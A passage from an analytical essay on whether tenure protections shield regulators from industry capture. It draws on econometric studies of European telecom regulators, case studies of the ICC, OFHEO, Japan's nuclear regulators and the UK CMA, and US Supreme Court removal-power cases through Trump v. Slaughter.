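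Lower prices do not necessarily mean that elected commissioners follow their mandate more faithfully. A utility commission normally has to keep prices reasonable while letting the company recover its legitimate costs. If fuel costs rise by $50 million a year and the commission refuses any price increase, it resists the company and pleases voters but fails to carry out its mandate. The company may then cut maintenance, which may make electricity less reliable.

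Elected commissioners have not kept every price low. In telecommunications, new companies paid higher fees to lease lines from established ones in states with elected commissioners. Perhaps voters notice their own telephone bills but don't know about these wholesale fees. If so, elections make regulators responsive on the prices that voters can see, which is a narrower achievement than enforcing a statute.

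### What new telephone companies paid

Edwards and Waverman (2006), in *The Effects of Public Ownership and Regulatory Independence on Regulatory Outcomes*, studied one of those less visible prices in Europe, the interconnection charge. This is the per-minute fee a new telephone company pays the former monopoly when one of its customers calls somebody on the former monopoly's network. A difference of a few per cent in the charge could decide whether the new company made a profit.

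The data consisted of 101 observations from fifteen EU countries between 1997 and 2003. Governments still owned 41% of the former monopolies on average, so many of them shared in the profits of a company they were supposed to regulate. A government that planned to sell its shares had even more reason to protect the company from competition. Michael Beesley, who advised on reform in Britain, reportedly said that "privatization is the enemy of liberalization".

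Edwards and Waverman scored each regulator on twelve features, including fixed terms, the legislature's role in appointments, staff, budget, and whether money came from industry fees or the government. Each feature counted for up to one point, and the average score was about 6.5. In their main model, a fully state-owned company could charge more than a fully private one by:

1.757 − 0.199 × S eurocents per minute,

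where S is the regulator's score. They also estimated a second version, which they preferred, to deal with the possibility that something else had affected both independence and charges.

| Regulator's score | Extra charge, main model | Extra charge, preferred version |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.96 | 1.24 |
| 6.5 (average) | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| 8.5 | 0.07 | −0.31 |

These effects are large, since the average charge over the period was 1.07 eurocents. The negative figure implies that a state-owned company under a very independent regulator charged less than a private one, but it probably reflects the difficulty of fitting a straight line to so few countries.

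Where the state owned no shares, independence made no detectable difference. In the main model, one more feature of independence changed the charge by 0.004 eurocents, with a margin of error of about 0.07 in either direction. In Britain, for example, the former monopoly, BT, was entirely private and the regulator scored a below-average 5.75 for independence, yet charges were the lowest in the sample in both 1998 and 2003.

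Formal independence seems to have restrained the government when the government itself wanted what the firm wanted, which supports premises 2 and 3 in that situation. But a private monopoly gains just as much from high charges, and the regulator's independence from ministers did not visibly reduce what the monopoly could charge. Private companies may have influenced regulators by other routes, or may have had little influence over ministers to begin with. The data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

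The study provides little evidence about tenure. Fixed terms are one of its twelve features, but none of the twelve concerns the grounds for dismissal. Eleven countries had fixed terms throughout the period and the other four never did, so the data contain no case of a country introducing them. In 2003, charges averaged 0.64 eurocents in the countries with fixed terms and 0.88 in those without. Most of that gap comes from Finland, and without it the average for the other three is 0.70.

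The preferred version also has a weakness. It sorts the observations into thirds by independence score and uses a regulator's third instead of its exact score, which reduces the influence of small scoring errors. But if well-governed countries have both independent regulators and low charges, they will still mostly fall in the top third, so the original problem largely remains.

Edwards and Waverman suspected a bias in the opposite direction. They thought countries with strong informal traditions of leaving regulators alone would adopt fewer formal safeguards than countries with weak traditions, which would make independence look less useful than it is. Britain, with its modest score and low charges, could be an example.

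One advantage of this study is that its outcome is fairly close to the regulators' mandate, since EU law required interconnection charges to reflect costs. In practice, charges bore little relation to population density, which is one of the main influences on the cost of a telephone network. Average charges fell from 1.45 to 0.71 eurocents between 1998 and 2003, and the researchers found no change in costs that could explain the fall. Lower charges therefore probably reflected costs more closely, although the researchers had no direct measure of costs to confirm this.

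### Investment by utilities

Commitment theory predicts that companies will invest more if they trust the government not to change the rules afterwards. *Independent Agencies, Political Interference and Firm Investment* (Cambini and Rondi, 2017) tested this on publicly traded energy, telecommunications, water and transport companies in the same fifteen countries between 1994 and 2004. Most of these countries created independent telecoms regulators around 1996 and energy regulators around 1998, which allowed a comparison of investment before and after.

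An independent regulator raised companies' investment rates by around 1.2% to 3.3%. The effect was larger in telecommunications and smaller in water. But governments' party preferences still affected investment after a regulator was in place, and political interference reduced it. An earlier version, *Regulatory Independence and Political Interference* (2010), found that investment rose under conservative governments, but that this effect seemed to reverse when there was an independent regulator.

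In his discussion of the paper, the economist Michiel Bijlsma pointed out that some governments create a regulator to signal that they will leave companies alone, and that they might have done so anyway. Cambini and Rondi tried to address this by predicting where independent regulators would appear from features of each country's political system, such as the rule of law and the number of parties in parliament. This method works only if those features affect investment only through the regulator. Cambini and Rondi found no sign of a direct effect, but the rule of law could easily encourage investment by itself, and I would not expect a sample of this kind to settle the question.

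These results are relevant to premise 3 and to commitment more generally, but barely to capture. The companies in these studies wanted the government to keep its promise, and Cambini and Rondi deliberately left lobbying out of their analysis. High investment could even result from capture, because companies also invest more when a friendly regulator lets them charge too much.

Contracts in Latin America provide slightly more direct evidence. Cambini and Rondi cite work by Guasch and colleagues on 307 transport and water concessions in five countries between 1989 and 2000. Having a regulator made renegotiation 5% to 7.3% less likely. Companies sometimes win a contract with a low bid and then press for better terms, so fewer renegotiations may mean that regulators resisted them. But governments also reopen contracts, and the figure does not separate renegotiations sought by governments from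 those sought by companies.

Independence has shown less benefit for competition agencies, which police mergers and price-fixing. Guidi (2015), in *Delegating political powers to regulatory agencies does not guarantee better policy enforcement*, found that the formal independence of national competition agencies in the EU had no significant effect on foreign investment or consumer prices. This is weak evidence that independence fails to improve enforcement, since both outcomes depend on many things besides competition law, and an agency could enforce the law much better without noticeably changing either.

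### Law and practice

Most of these studies measure how independent regulators are by law. If ministers routinely ignore the law, a study could find no benefit from formal independence even though actual independence works well.

*De facto independence after delegation* (Maggetti 2007) compared regulators' formal independence with their actual independence using fuzzy-set analysis, which gives each case a degree of membership between 0 and 1. For example, a regulator with strong statutory protection might score 0.8 for formal independence. If formal independence were sufficient for actual independence, that regulator would score at least 0.8 in practice, so a score of 0.4 would count against sufficiency. If formal independence were necessary, no regulator could score higher in practice than on paper, so one with 0.3 on paper and 0.7 in practice would count against necessity.

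Maggetti found that formal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for independence in practice. In *The independence of regulatory authorities*, Gilardi and Maggetti (2010) reach the same conclusion about independence from both industry and politicians.

Hanretty and Koop (2012), in *Shall the law set them free?*, found that formal independence, as set out in law, was an important predictor of actual independence. They measured political influence indirectly, using appointments of chief executives at Western European agencies. The rule of law and the number of political actors who could block a change in policy also mattered.

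The two findings are compatible. A statute can make interference less likely on average without guaranteeing any particular agency's independence, and some agencies can earn independence without a statute. How much a statute helps probably depends on whether the country's politicians generally obey laws they find inconvenient. Premise 3 is therefore more convincing for countries where courts would enforce a commissioner's tenure than for those where a minister could force her out anyway.

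Appointments only partly measure political influence. A minister may choose a chief executive from his own party who then resists him, or a technical expert who avoids conflict. We can also learn little about firms' influence from either choice.

Thatcher's *Regulation after delegation* examined European regulatory agencies' relationships with politicians and with the companies they regulated. The agencies had considerable protection from politicians in their appointments and tenure. Most senior officials neither came from the companies they regulated nor left to join them, and in some countries companies and agencies fought each other in court. But the agencies intervened little in mergers, even though merger rulings are among their most important and visible decisions. This could be a sign of capture, or most of the mergers could have been harmless, or companies could have dropped the worst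 ones before asking for approval. For premise 4, the career patterns and lawsuits are mildly reassuring, and the merger record is ambiguous.

### What the indices count

An index of independence has to combine very different features into one number, so a regulator's ranking can depend on how the researcher weights them. Suppose a researcher gives one point each for fixed terms, protection from dismissal, an independent budget, control over staff and a separate headquarters. Regulator A has only the first two, and regulator B has only the other three, so B scores higher, by three points to two. If the researcher decides that tenure matters more and counts the first two features double, A scores higher, by four to three.

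Edwards and Waverman gave their twelve features equal weight because they had no prior information about which mattered most, so fixed terms count exactly as much as whether a regulator covers several industries. Their index had a correlation of about 0.4 with each of two other measures of telecoms regulators' independence, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Its correlation with the European Commission's comments on whether regulators were independent was only 0.17. Different measures of independence may therefore be measuring rather different things.

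Hanretty and Koop, in *Measuring the Formal Independence of Regulatory Agencies*, tried to estimate the weights from data on 175 agencies worldwide. They treated formal independence as a trait that cannot be observed directly but that individual rules indicate to different degrees. Some of the items in earlier indices turned out to be poor guides to independence.

This makes the weights less arbitrary, but it does not identify which rules help a regulator resist a firm. A rule can be typical of very independent agencies without having much effect on their decisions. To measure the effect of protection from dismissal, a researcher would need agencies that gained or lost that protection while their other rules stayed the same. Such cases are rare because legislatures usually set terms, funding and powers together.

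### From prices to safety

Governments also choose which regulators to make independent. *The Formal Independence of Regulators* (Gilardi, 2005) tests whether the need for credibility and the fear of successors explain these choices across 17 countries and seven sectors. Both motives are strongest where investors or political opponents are watching closely, so regulators that deal with prices and market entry tend to be the most independent.

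The statistical evidence is biased in the same way, because researchers have mostly studied prices and investment. If a medicines regulator gave in to companies and accepted weaker tests, prices might fall and investment might rise, so a researcher using either measure would record an improvement.

Counting enforcement actions would not be much better, since a fall in fines could mean that companies had started to obey the rules or that inspectors had stopped looking. A more useful study would follow individual decisions, as the studies of patent examiners and bank ratings did. It could compare how a regulator treats similar violations by firms with and without political allies, before and after the government gains the power to dismiss the regulator's members. If tenure protects regulators from political pressure, as its supporters claim, firms with allies should be treated more gently after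 the change, and other firms should see little difference.

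## Four regulators under pressure from industry and government

Tenure protects commissioners' jobs, but not their commission's budget or powers. A commission needs political allies to keep those, and independence may leave it with none except the industry it regulates. This is the most serious objection to premise 4 (that no other channel of influence undoes the gain from tenure), because tenure itself may help create such a channel.

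### The objection that independence isolates

The political scientist Marver Bernstein gave this objection its best-known form in *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955). He described a four-stage life cycle: gestation, youth, maturity and old age. In gestation, anger at some abuse builds for years until the legislature passes a law, usually a compromise. The young commission is keen but inexperienced, and the firms it faces have better lawyers. By maturity, the campaigners and politicians who fought for the law have moved on, and the commission, left without allies, mostly avoids conflict. In old age it protects the industry's existing arrangements, until a scandal or emergency starts the cycle again.

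Bernstein generalised from a small number of American commissions. His cycle is also hard to test because it has no fixed timetable, so an old commission that is still tough may not have reached the later stages yet.

Huntington (1952), in *The Marasmus of the ICC* (marasmus is a medical term for wasting away), had already suggested how a regulator can come to depend on the firms it regulates. In Huntington's view, an agency stays healthy only while its political supporters outweigh its opponents, because supporters win it money, defend its powers and stop other agencies from absorbing it. If its original supporters lose interest, it has to find new ones, and the firms it regulates may be the only organised group still paying attention. Protecting commissioners from dismissal does not solve this problem. Huntington concluded that a commission that depends on one narrow interest has lost its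 claim to independence, and that the government should put it under an agency with broader support.

This remedy of bringing a regulator closer to elected leaders works only if those leaders and their departments serve the public better than the industry does. According to premise 2 of the case for tenure, firms press regulators mainly through those same leaders. If that premise is right, the remedy could make capture easier.

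The American law professors Michael Livermore and Richard Revesz provide arguments for both sides. In *Can Executive Review Help Prevent Capture?* (2013), they see White House review of proposed rules as a possible check on capture. The reviewing office relies on cost-benefit analysis, and presidents have traditionally chosen its directors from universities rather than interest groups. It also deals with every industry, so any single industry should find it harder to win over than a specialist agency.

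But the office rarely looks at what agencies fail to do. Livermore and Revesz (2013), in *Regulatory Review, Capture, and Agency Inaction*, consider this a basic flaw because special interests may want delay and weak rules as often as they want too much regulation. Suppose an agency plans to restrict a toxic solvent. The manufacturer can ask the White House to weaken or delay the restriction. But if the manufacturer has already persuaded the agency not to propose one, the White House has nothing to review. Reviewing only proposed rules therefore gives firms that want less regulation a much better second chance than it gives the public. Livermore and Revesz, in *The Anti-Capture Justification for Regulatory Review*, suggest that the office also examine petitions for new rules that agencies have rejected or left unanswered.

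The law professor Sidney Shapiro is less hopeful about politicians. In *Rulemaking Inaction and the Failure of Administrative Law*, he argues that American courts have largely left it to politicians to deal with agencies that fail to issue rules. He calls political accountability a "Maginot Line" for the people regulation is supposed to protect, after the French fortifications that the German army went around in 1940. He wants judges to demand fuller explanations from agencies that do nothing.

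Political pressure can also look like industry capture to outsiders. In a review of Carpenter and Moss's book, Wallach describes a chapter by Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer on mine safety. Critics of the US mine safety agency think the industry dominates it, because it tends to get tough after a fatal accident and then relax, but Gordon and Hafer suggest the agency is responding to changes in the political climate. If they are right, closer ties to politicians would not make its enforcement steadier.

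If the objection is right and isolation is the main danger, regulators with secure tenure should gradually come to favour the industries they regulate, and those close to politicians should resist better. If the reply is right and firms capture regulators mainly through politicians, the regulators closest to politicians should be the most captured.

### The Interstate Commerce Commission and the railways

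ICC commissioners had fixed terms, could lose their jobs only for cause, and from 1889 reported to no department. These protections stayed broadly the same for the next sixty years, while the commission's relationship with the railways changed almost completely.

Until the First World War, the Interstate Commerce Commission's main supporters were farmers and the merchants who sent goods by rail. The railways and the courts opposed the commission and kept it weak for two decades. Then farmers and shippers, with vigorous support from President Theodore Roosevelt, persuaded Congress to pass the Hepburn Act of 1906, which let the commission set maximum rates. Huntington considers the following decade the peak of the power and prestige that the commission drew from the public and the White House. The commission was toughest on the railways when it had the support of a president and organised customers,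 as the isolation objection predicts.

Much of this support disappeared after the war. The commission had ended the worst discrimination, so shippers had less to complain about. Farmers lost influence as more people moved to cities, and Presidents Harding and Coolidge were reluctant to restrict business. In 1920 Congress also told the commission to set rates that would give the railway industry as a whole a "fair return" on its capital. According to Huntington, the commission increasingly turned to the railways for political support.

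The railways benefited from this, particularly in competing with trucks. In 1932 the commission acknowledged that almost nobody wanted it to protect customers from high trucking charges. The demand for regulation came mainly from the railways, which wanted minimum trucking charges. The commission supported regulation anyway, and Congress gave it control of trucking in 1935. From 1937 to 1940 the commission required truckers, but not railways, to prove that their competitive price cuts were justified, even after Congress had made the rules on proof identical for both.

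The commission also did little to stop railways from co-operating on prices. In 1932 the major western railways agreed on an elaborate system for settling disputes over their rates. Members of the commission knew about the agreement for all eleven years it was in force, but never made the railways file it, although the law required them to. When the Justice Department found out in 1943, it asked the railways for a copy and got one within five days. The railways filed the agreement with the commission the same day and cancelled it nine days later.

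The railways defended the ICC's independence. In 1950 President Truman proposed to reorganise several commissions by giving each a chair of his choice with more control over administration. Railway witnesses and their associates dominated the Senate hearings. Senators rejected the ICC plan by 66 votes to 13, but allowed nearly identical plans for the FTC and the Federal Power Commission. They also rejected the plan for the Federal Communications Commission, but only just reached the 49 votes needed.

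Huntington shows convincingly that the commission sided with the railways, but it is less clear that independence was the reason. Commissioners had much the same tenure in 1910, when they were fighting the railways, as in 1940. Elected politicians also helped the railways. Congress wrote the 1920 and 1935 laws, and in 1948 it overrode the President's veto to let the commission exempt railways' joint rate-setting from competition law.

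Some of what looks like capture may therefore have been obedience to the statute. The best evidence against the commission comes from after 1940, when Congress told it to regulate all forms of transport fairly and impartially. Barge and shipping companies continued to complain that it favoured the railways. The Supreme Court upheld the commission in about 93% of cases from 1936 to 1940 but only 74% from 1946 to 1950, although several justices had also changed. The number of coastal cargo ships fell from 235 in 1939 to 78 in 1949. Huntington blames the war and competition from railways as well as the commission, and these figures don't show how much each contributed.

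The executive branch resisted the railways more than the commission did. The Justice Department took them to court, and Truman used his veto. This counts in favour of Huntington's proposal to split the commission into three, for rail, road and water, and place all three in the Department of Commerce. Ernest Williams attacked this part of the plan, but Huntington pointed out in *The ICC Re-Examined* that Williams had not defended the commission itself. A department that exists to promote business seems poorly suited to restraining railways. Congress did not adopt the plan, and the commission remained independent until Congress abolished it in 1995.

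### OFHEO and Fannie Mae

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac were shareholder-owned companies that Congress had chartered to buy mortgages from lenders. Investors expected the government to rescue the companies if they failed, so the companies could borrow cheaply, and some of the benefit reached home buyers. In 1992 Congress created the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO) to keep the two companies solvent. A strict regulator would have made them hold more capital or grow more slowly, which neither the companies nor the lenders who sold them mortgages wanted. Borrowers also had some reason to oppose strict regulation, because they would notice more expensive mortgages immediately but wouldn't notice the added safety until a crisis.

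OFHEO's director had a five-year term, but the law did not list the grounds on which the president could dismiss him. The agency was part of the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD). Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac paid its costs, but Congress decided each year how much it could spend. A company that wanted to punish OFHEO could therefore try to get its director dismissed or its budget cut.

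Armando Falcon, who became director of OFHEO in 1999, opened a special examination of Fannie Mae after accounting problems came to light at Freddie Mac. OFHEO (2006) found that Fannie Mae's senior managers had told their lobbyists to use contacts among congressional staff to get Congress to request an investigation of how OFHEO was conducting the examination. The managers had also told them to use those contacts to add language to a spending bill that would cut OFHEO's funding until it had a new director.

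Senator Kit Bond, a Missouri Republican, chaired the Senate subcommittee that handled HUD's budget. CFO (2006) reported that he asked HUD's inspector general to investigate OFHEO twice in 2004, and that his staff worked with Fannie Mae's lobbyists to set up one of the requests through a spending bill. The inspector general found that Falcon had acted within his authority when he released damaging information about Fannie Mae. According to National Mortgage News, senior members of the House and Senate spending committees still urged the president to take "swift action" to replace OFHEO's top officials. They cited Falcon's conduct of the Fannie Mae investigation and his agency's failure to spot the problems at Freddie Mac, the latter a fair criticism.

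Falcon was still in office several months later. In April 2005, after about six years of working with their committee, he told senators that he would probably not appear before them as director again (Falcon, 2005, *Regulatory Reform of the Housing Government-Sponsored Enterprises*). His successor's team finished the examination, which covered nearly 8 million pages of documents and found that Fannie Mae had overstated its income and capital by an estimated $10.6 billion. Managers had adjusted the accounts to hit the profit targets that determined their bonuses, and the chief executive, Franklin Raines, received over $90 million in six years. Fannie Mae agreed to pay $400 million in a settlement that OFHEO (2006) announced on the same day as its findings.

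OFHEO was describing an attack on itself, so it had a reason to make Fannie Mae's lobbying look as bad as possible. But the evidence for Bond's requests and the spending committees' appeal to the president does not depend on OFHEO's word. This makes the case unusually good evidence for premise 2. A firm worked through elected officials to threaten a regulator's job and his agency's funding, and investigators could trace the instructions to the firm's managers.

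Falcon's case is much weaker evidence that tenure helped. He stayed in office for at least several months after the demand for his removal, but the president seems to have been legally free to dismiss him. The fixed term may have made dismissing him more embarrassing, or the scandal at Fannie Mae may have done so, because he had just uncovered billions of dollars of false accounting there.

The examination also came too late to solve the larger problem. In 2006 OFHEO was still asking Congress for the powers it needed to keep the companies safe, and two years later the government had to take control of both. HousingWire reported that at hearings in 2010 former regulators blamed resistance to reform legislation, and Falcon spoke of "a failure of leadership" at Fannie Mae. In *Testimony of James B. Lockhart* (2010), Falcon's successor also pointed to flaws in the regulatory structure. An opinion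 piece in The Nation blamed Democrats in Congress, including Barney Frank and Maxine Waters, for denying OFHEO serious power. A Republican senator had led the attack on the examination, so OFHEO could not depend on either party. It was not insulated from politicians, and firmer tenure for its director would not have given it the powers that Congress withheld.

### Japan's nuclear regulators

Before 2011, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) oversaw Japan's nuclear plants. It belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which also promoted nuclear power. NISA's head was a ministry official with no fixed term, and staff moved between the agency and the rest of the ministry. An inspector who shut down a plant could therefore expect to work later for officials whose energy policy she had disrupted.

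In March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Tokyo Electric Power Company's (TEPCO's) Fukushima Daiichi plant and knocked out the power for cooling its reactors, three of which melted down. Japan's parliament appointed a ten-member commission of inquiry that included scientists, lawyers, doctors and a local resident. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the commission held 900 hours of hearings and found in 2012 that the relationship between TEPCO and its regulator, NISA, had amounted to "regulatory capture".

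The inquiry reported that NISA and TEPCO had both known since 2006 that a tsunami as high as the site could cut off all its electricity. NISA also knew that TEPCO had not prepared for this, but gave it no specific instructions to do so. This is strong evidence that NISA failed to enforce its mandate. It is less clear that the industry deliberately caused the failure, as Carpenter and Moss's stricter definition of capture requires. NISA's own ministry also wanted the plants to keep running, so the agency might have been lenient even if TEPCO had never lobbied it.

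Close political and administrative supervision did not help NISA stand up to the industry. The kind of department Huntington wanted for the ICC, one with a "broader outlook", is useful only if it has no competing goal of its own.

In September 2012, parliament replaced NISA with the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA). The prime minister appoints its five members for five-year terms with parliament's consent, and can dismiss them only on limited grounds. The same reform also gave the regulator a new parent ministry, the Ministry of the Environment, and restricted its staff from moving back to ministries that promote nuclear power.

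The NRA has been willing to impose heavy costs on companies. In 2021 it barred TEPCO from operating its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant because of security failures, and did not lift the ban until the end of 2023. In November 2024 it refused to let a reactor at Tsuruga restart because there might be an active fault beneath it. This was its first refusal under the rules it introduced after Fukushima.

The NRA has conceded more on the age of reactors. Japan had limited them to 40 years of operation, with one extension of up to 20. After the energy crisis of 2022, the government wanted to exclude years in which a reactor had stood idle from this limit, so that some could run for more than 60 years after they first started. In February 2023, the NRA approved a new inspection system for this plan by four votes to one. The dissenter, the geologist Akira Ishiwatari, objected that the change did not make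 reactors safer. He kept his seat until his term ended in September 2024, and before then led the review that found against the Tsuruga reactor.

Ishiwatari's tenure probably made it easier for him to dissent, though nobody seems to have tried to dismiss him. But the government still got its plan through parliament in 2023 without removing any commissioners. The plan moved the limit on operating life from the law that the NRA enforces to one that the economy ministry administers.

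The regulator also still depends on companies for data. In January 2026 Chubu Electric disclosed that it might have selected earthquake data improperly in its application to restart the Hamaoka plant, and the NRA suspended its review. A private follow-up inquiry, the Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident (2026), raises a different concern by contrasting two styles of regulation. Under "homework style" regulation, the authority sets tasks, and a plant that completes them counts as safe. Under the "objective-driven" style, which the inquiry associates with the United States, the authority sets a goal, such as protecting residents in an accident, and the operator has to work out how to meet it. An independent regulator can also use the homework style, and may then miss the same dangers as a captured one if its tasks don't cover them.

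The NRA's record is clearly better than NISA's, but tenure may explain only a small part of the difference. After 2011 the public was far more hostile to nuclear power, local governments were more cautious about restarts, and the safety rules were stricter. A regulator inside the old ministry might also have become tougher for a few years, as Bernstein would expect of any agency after a disaster.

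### The UK Competition and Markets Authority

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) reviews mergers and enforces competition and consumer law in the United Kingdom. The business secretary appoints its chair for a fixed term and can dismiss the chair for reasons such as incapacity or misbehaviour. Groups of independent panel members, rather than the chair, decide the most important merger cases. These rules formally give the CMA considerable protection from both ministers and companies.

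The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) had annoyed several large companies. The technology industry criticised it in 2023 for initially blocking Microsoft's purchase of the games company Activision, and it later held up a merger between Vodafone and Three before approving it. The Labour government that took office in 2024 made economic growth its main goal. Classic FM's *Chair of UK's competition regulator removed by government* (2025) reported that the prime minister and two senior colleagues wrote to the CMA and other regulators on Christmas Eve, telling them to remove barriers to growth.

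The CMA tried to accommodate them. It had already promised to consider more flexible remedies in merger cases, which might let companies go ahead with a deal if they fixed the parts that harmed competition. It announced a Growth and Investment Council to advise it. According to the law firm Willkie, the CMA also wrote to the government on 13 January 2025 that it was "fully supportive" of the focus on growth.

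Eight days later its chair, Marcus Bokkerink, left. A ministerial statement, *The Competition and Markets Authority* (UK Parliament, 2025), said that he had resigned and that the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, had accepted his resignation. But *CMA's problems 'greater than one man'* (The Global Legal Post) reported that Reynolds had asked him to step down. The chancellor, Rachel Reeves, said that Bokkerink had a different strategic approach and that he recognised he should make way for somebody who shared the government's mission. Government sources told the BBC that ministers wanted to send a signal about growth while Reeves and Reynolds were in Davos seeking investment (*Government ousts UK competition watchdog chair*).

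Bokkerink left when ministers asked him to, so they never had to show that he was incapable or had misbehaved. Barkow had observed that American officials with for-cause protection also tend to leave when asked. Bokkerink did make his disagreement public. Retail Week reported that he warned against letting competition authorities become "vulnerable to short-term expediency or vested interests".

The interim replacement was Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon in the UK. The UK government's announcement, *Former Amazon boss named interim chair of CMA* (2025), presented his experience in technology as an advantage. He has since become permanent chair. According to the law firm Macfarlanes, the appointment met with reservations and some concern about how the CMA now approaches enforcement. Ministers also issued a new "strategic steer" that asked the CMA to support growth as the overriding national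 priority. The CMA began a programme to make its work faster, more predictable and more proportionate. The Grocer reports that a review under Gurr then led the government to consult on how the CMA reaches its decisions.

This does not prove capture. There is no public evidence that Amazon, Microsoft or any other company asked for Bokkerink's removal, and an elected government may honestly believe that looser merger control will make the country richer. Ministers seem to have cared more about the confidence of investors in general than about particular firms. But companies that had disliked the CMA's decisions got a more sympathetic approach without having to persuade the CMA. Even if they did not lobby, the pressure reached the regulator through ministers, as premise 2 predicts. The CMA's concessions before 21 January also suggest that ministers can change a regulator's behaviour without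 removing anyone, although in this case they evidently wanted more.

### What tenure did in each case

| Regulator | Protection for its leaders | Main route of pressure | What tenure did |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICC | Fixed terms and dismissal only for cause | The railways' political support for the commission, and laws from Congress | Limited presidential control, but did not stop the commission from siding with the railways |
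| OFHEO | A five-year term, with no listed grounds for dismissal | Fannie Mae's allies on the spending committees | May have delayed the director's departure, but did not protect the budget |
| NISA | None | A parent ministry that promoted nuclear power, and TEPCO | Nothing, because its head had none |
| NRA | Five-year terms and limited grounds for dismissal | Government energy policy and changes in the law | Probably made it easier to dissent and to refuse a restart |
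| CMA | A fixed term and limited grounds for dismissal | Ministers who wanted growth | Very little, because the chair resigned on request |

The isolation objection fits the ICC best. The railways' customers had stopped paying attention and two presidents had little interest in it, so the railways were the main organised group left. In the other cases, the regulator had plenty of contact with politicians, who were a large part of the problem. Isolation therefore seems dangerous mainly for commissions whose original supporters have lost interest, which suggests that these commissions need other organised supporters more than a minister in charge.

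Four cases can't establish how common either problem is, especially as people study regulators mostly after something has gone wrong. Protection from dismissal may leave no trace when it works, because a president who knows he cannot fire a commissioner may never try, and a company that knows this may never ask him to. The ICC's critics could count its favours to the railways, but not the times when a president might have pressured it and didn't.

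The CMA case suggests that legal protection works only if the official is willing to use it. Had Bokkerink refused to resign, ministers would have had to find a lawful reason to dismiss him, and possibly defend it in court, or else put up with him until his term ended. But he would have had to stay in a job where the government openly did not want him.

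## When the law lets governments dismiss regulators

Marcus Bokkerink left the UK's competition authority when ministers asked him to, so no court had to decide whether they could have forced him out. Several American commissioners sued after President Trump dismissed them in 2025. Their cases depended on whether Congress may protect regulators from dismissal by the President. The Supreme Court ruled in 1935 that Congress could do so, but reversed that position in 2026, with an exception for the central bank.

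### A postmaster and a commissioner

The first important case was *Myers v. United States* (1926). An 1876 law required the President to get the Senate's consent before dismissing a postmaster. Woodrow Wilson fired Frank Myers, the postmaster of Portland, Oregon, without that consent, and Myers sued for back pay. Chief Justice William Howard Taft, a former President, ruled against him. Taft reasoned that a President relies on other people to carry out the laws and must be able to remove those he can no longer take responsibility for.

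The law in *Myers* gave the Senate a veto over dismissals but did not limit the President's reasons for them. Judges have argued ever since about whether Taft's reasoning also rules out for-cause protection.

Nine years later, *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935) seemed to settle the matter. William Humphrey was a former Republican congressman who joined the FTC in 1925. According to a history that Justice Gorsuch cites, he had close ties to timber companies in the Northwest that the commission had investigated. He told newspapers that the FTC was "an instrument of oppression and disturbance and injury". Franklin Roosevelt asked him to resign and, when he refused, fired him in a one-line letter that gave no cause. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and his executor sued for the unpaid salary.

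The Court ruled unanimously for the executor. It described the FTC's work as "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial", because the commission filled in the details of Congress's ban on unfair competition, wrote reports for Congress and advised courts on remedies. It concluded that commissioners exercised none of the President's executive power, so *Myers* did not apply to them.

The leading precedent for regulators' tenure protected a man with friends in a regulated industry from a President who wanted a more active commission.

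Congress relied on the decision within weeks, when the House amended the bill that created the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) to give the board's members the same protection. The NLRB handles disputes between employers and unions. By 2026 dozens of agencies had this protection against dismissal.

### Firms take up the President's cause

The Court began to narrow the protection in challenges by private parties. *Seila Law v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2020) started when the bureau demanded documents from a law firm it was investigating. The firm argued that the bureau was unconstitutional because it was run by a single director whom the President could dismiss only for cause. The Court held that the director's protection was unconstitutional. It now treated dismissal at will as the general rule, with exceptions for some junior officers and for expert commissions with several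 members. Chief Justice John Roberts suggested that Congress could solve the problem by turning the bureau into a commission.

In *Collins v. Yellen* (2021), the Court applied the same rule to the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which had replaced OFHEO in 2008 as the regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Congress had given the agency's director the for-cause protection that OFHEO's director never had. Shareholders in the two companies challenged that protection because they objected to a deal that sent the companies' profits to the Treasury. The Court struck down the protection but held that, to undo the deal, the shareholders would have to show that the protection had harmed them.

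The law firm and the shareholders challenged a regulator's tenure to escape its decision, and had no obvious stake in presidential power for its own sake. SpaceX and two other employers did the same in 2025, when they persuaded a federal appeals court to halt NLRB cases against them. For-cause protection can therefore be a liability for a regulator if courts may strike it down. The law firm Paul, Weiss thinks companies may now challenge the FTC's past orders and rules too, because the Supreme Court did not decide in 2026 whether they remain valid.

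### The majority's argument in *Trump v. Slaughter*

When Trump returned to office in January 2025, the FTC had three Democratic commissioners and two Republicans. The Democratic chair, Lina Khan, resigned after he named a new chair, as is customary, which left two commissioners from each party. In March he dismissed both Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, but did not accuse either of inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

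Slaughter, whom Trump had himself nominated in 2018, won in the lower courts, because *Humphrey's* concerned the same agency and the same sentence of the same statute. The Supreme Court suspended the order that would have let her keep working, and on 29 June 2026 it ruled against her by six votes to three. Roberts's majority opinion has five main steps:

1. The Constitution gives "the executive Power" to one President, who must take care that the laws are faithfully executed.
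2. He cannot execute the laws alone, so other officials use his power on his behalf.
3. He can be responsible for what they do only if he can dismiss them at will.
4. The FTC uses executive power when it makes binding rules, decides cases against firms and sues them in federal court.
5. The President can therefore dismiss its commissioners at will.

The 1935 Court avoided this conclusion by denying step 4. That denial is hard to defend now, because the FTC administers about 80 statutes and its lawsuits can end in penalties of hundreds of millions of dollars. The Court had already conceded in 1988 that even the FTC's powers in 1935 would count as executive "at least to some degree".

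The argument depends mostly on step 3. Roberts pointed out that most American states in the 1780s had weak governors who could act only with the consent of a council. The framers rejected this model, and Alexander Hamilton argued that a divided executive tends to "conceal faults and destroy responsibility". In 1789 the First Congress spent days debating who could dismiss the heads of the new departments. James Madison argued that the power to remove them was executive, so Congress had no right to reduce it. Congress then passed a law that assumed the President could remove the Secretary of Foreign Affairs, and Roberts treated that as settling the question.

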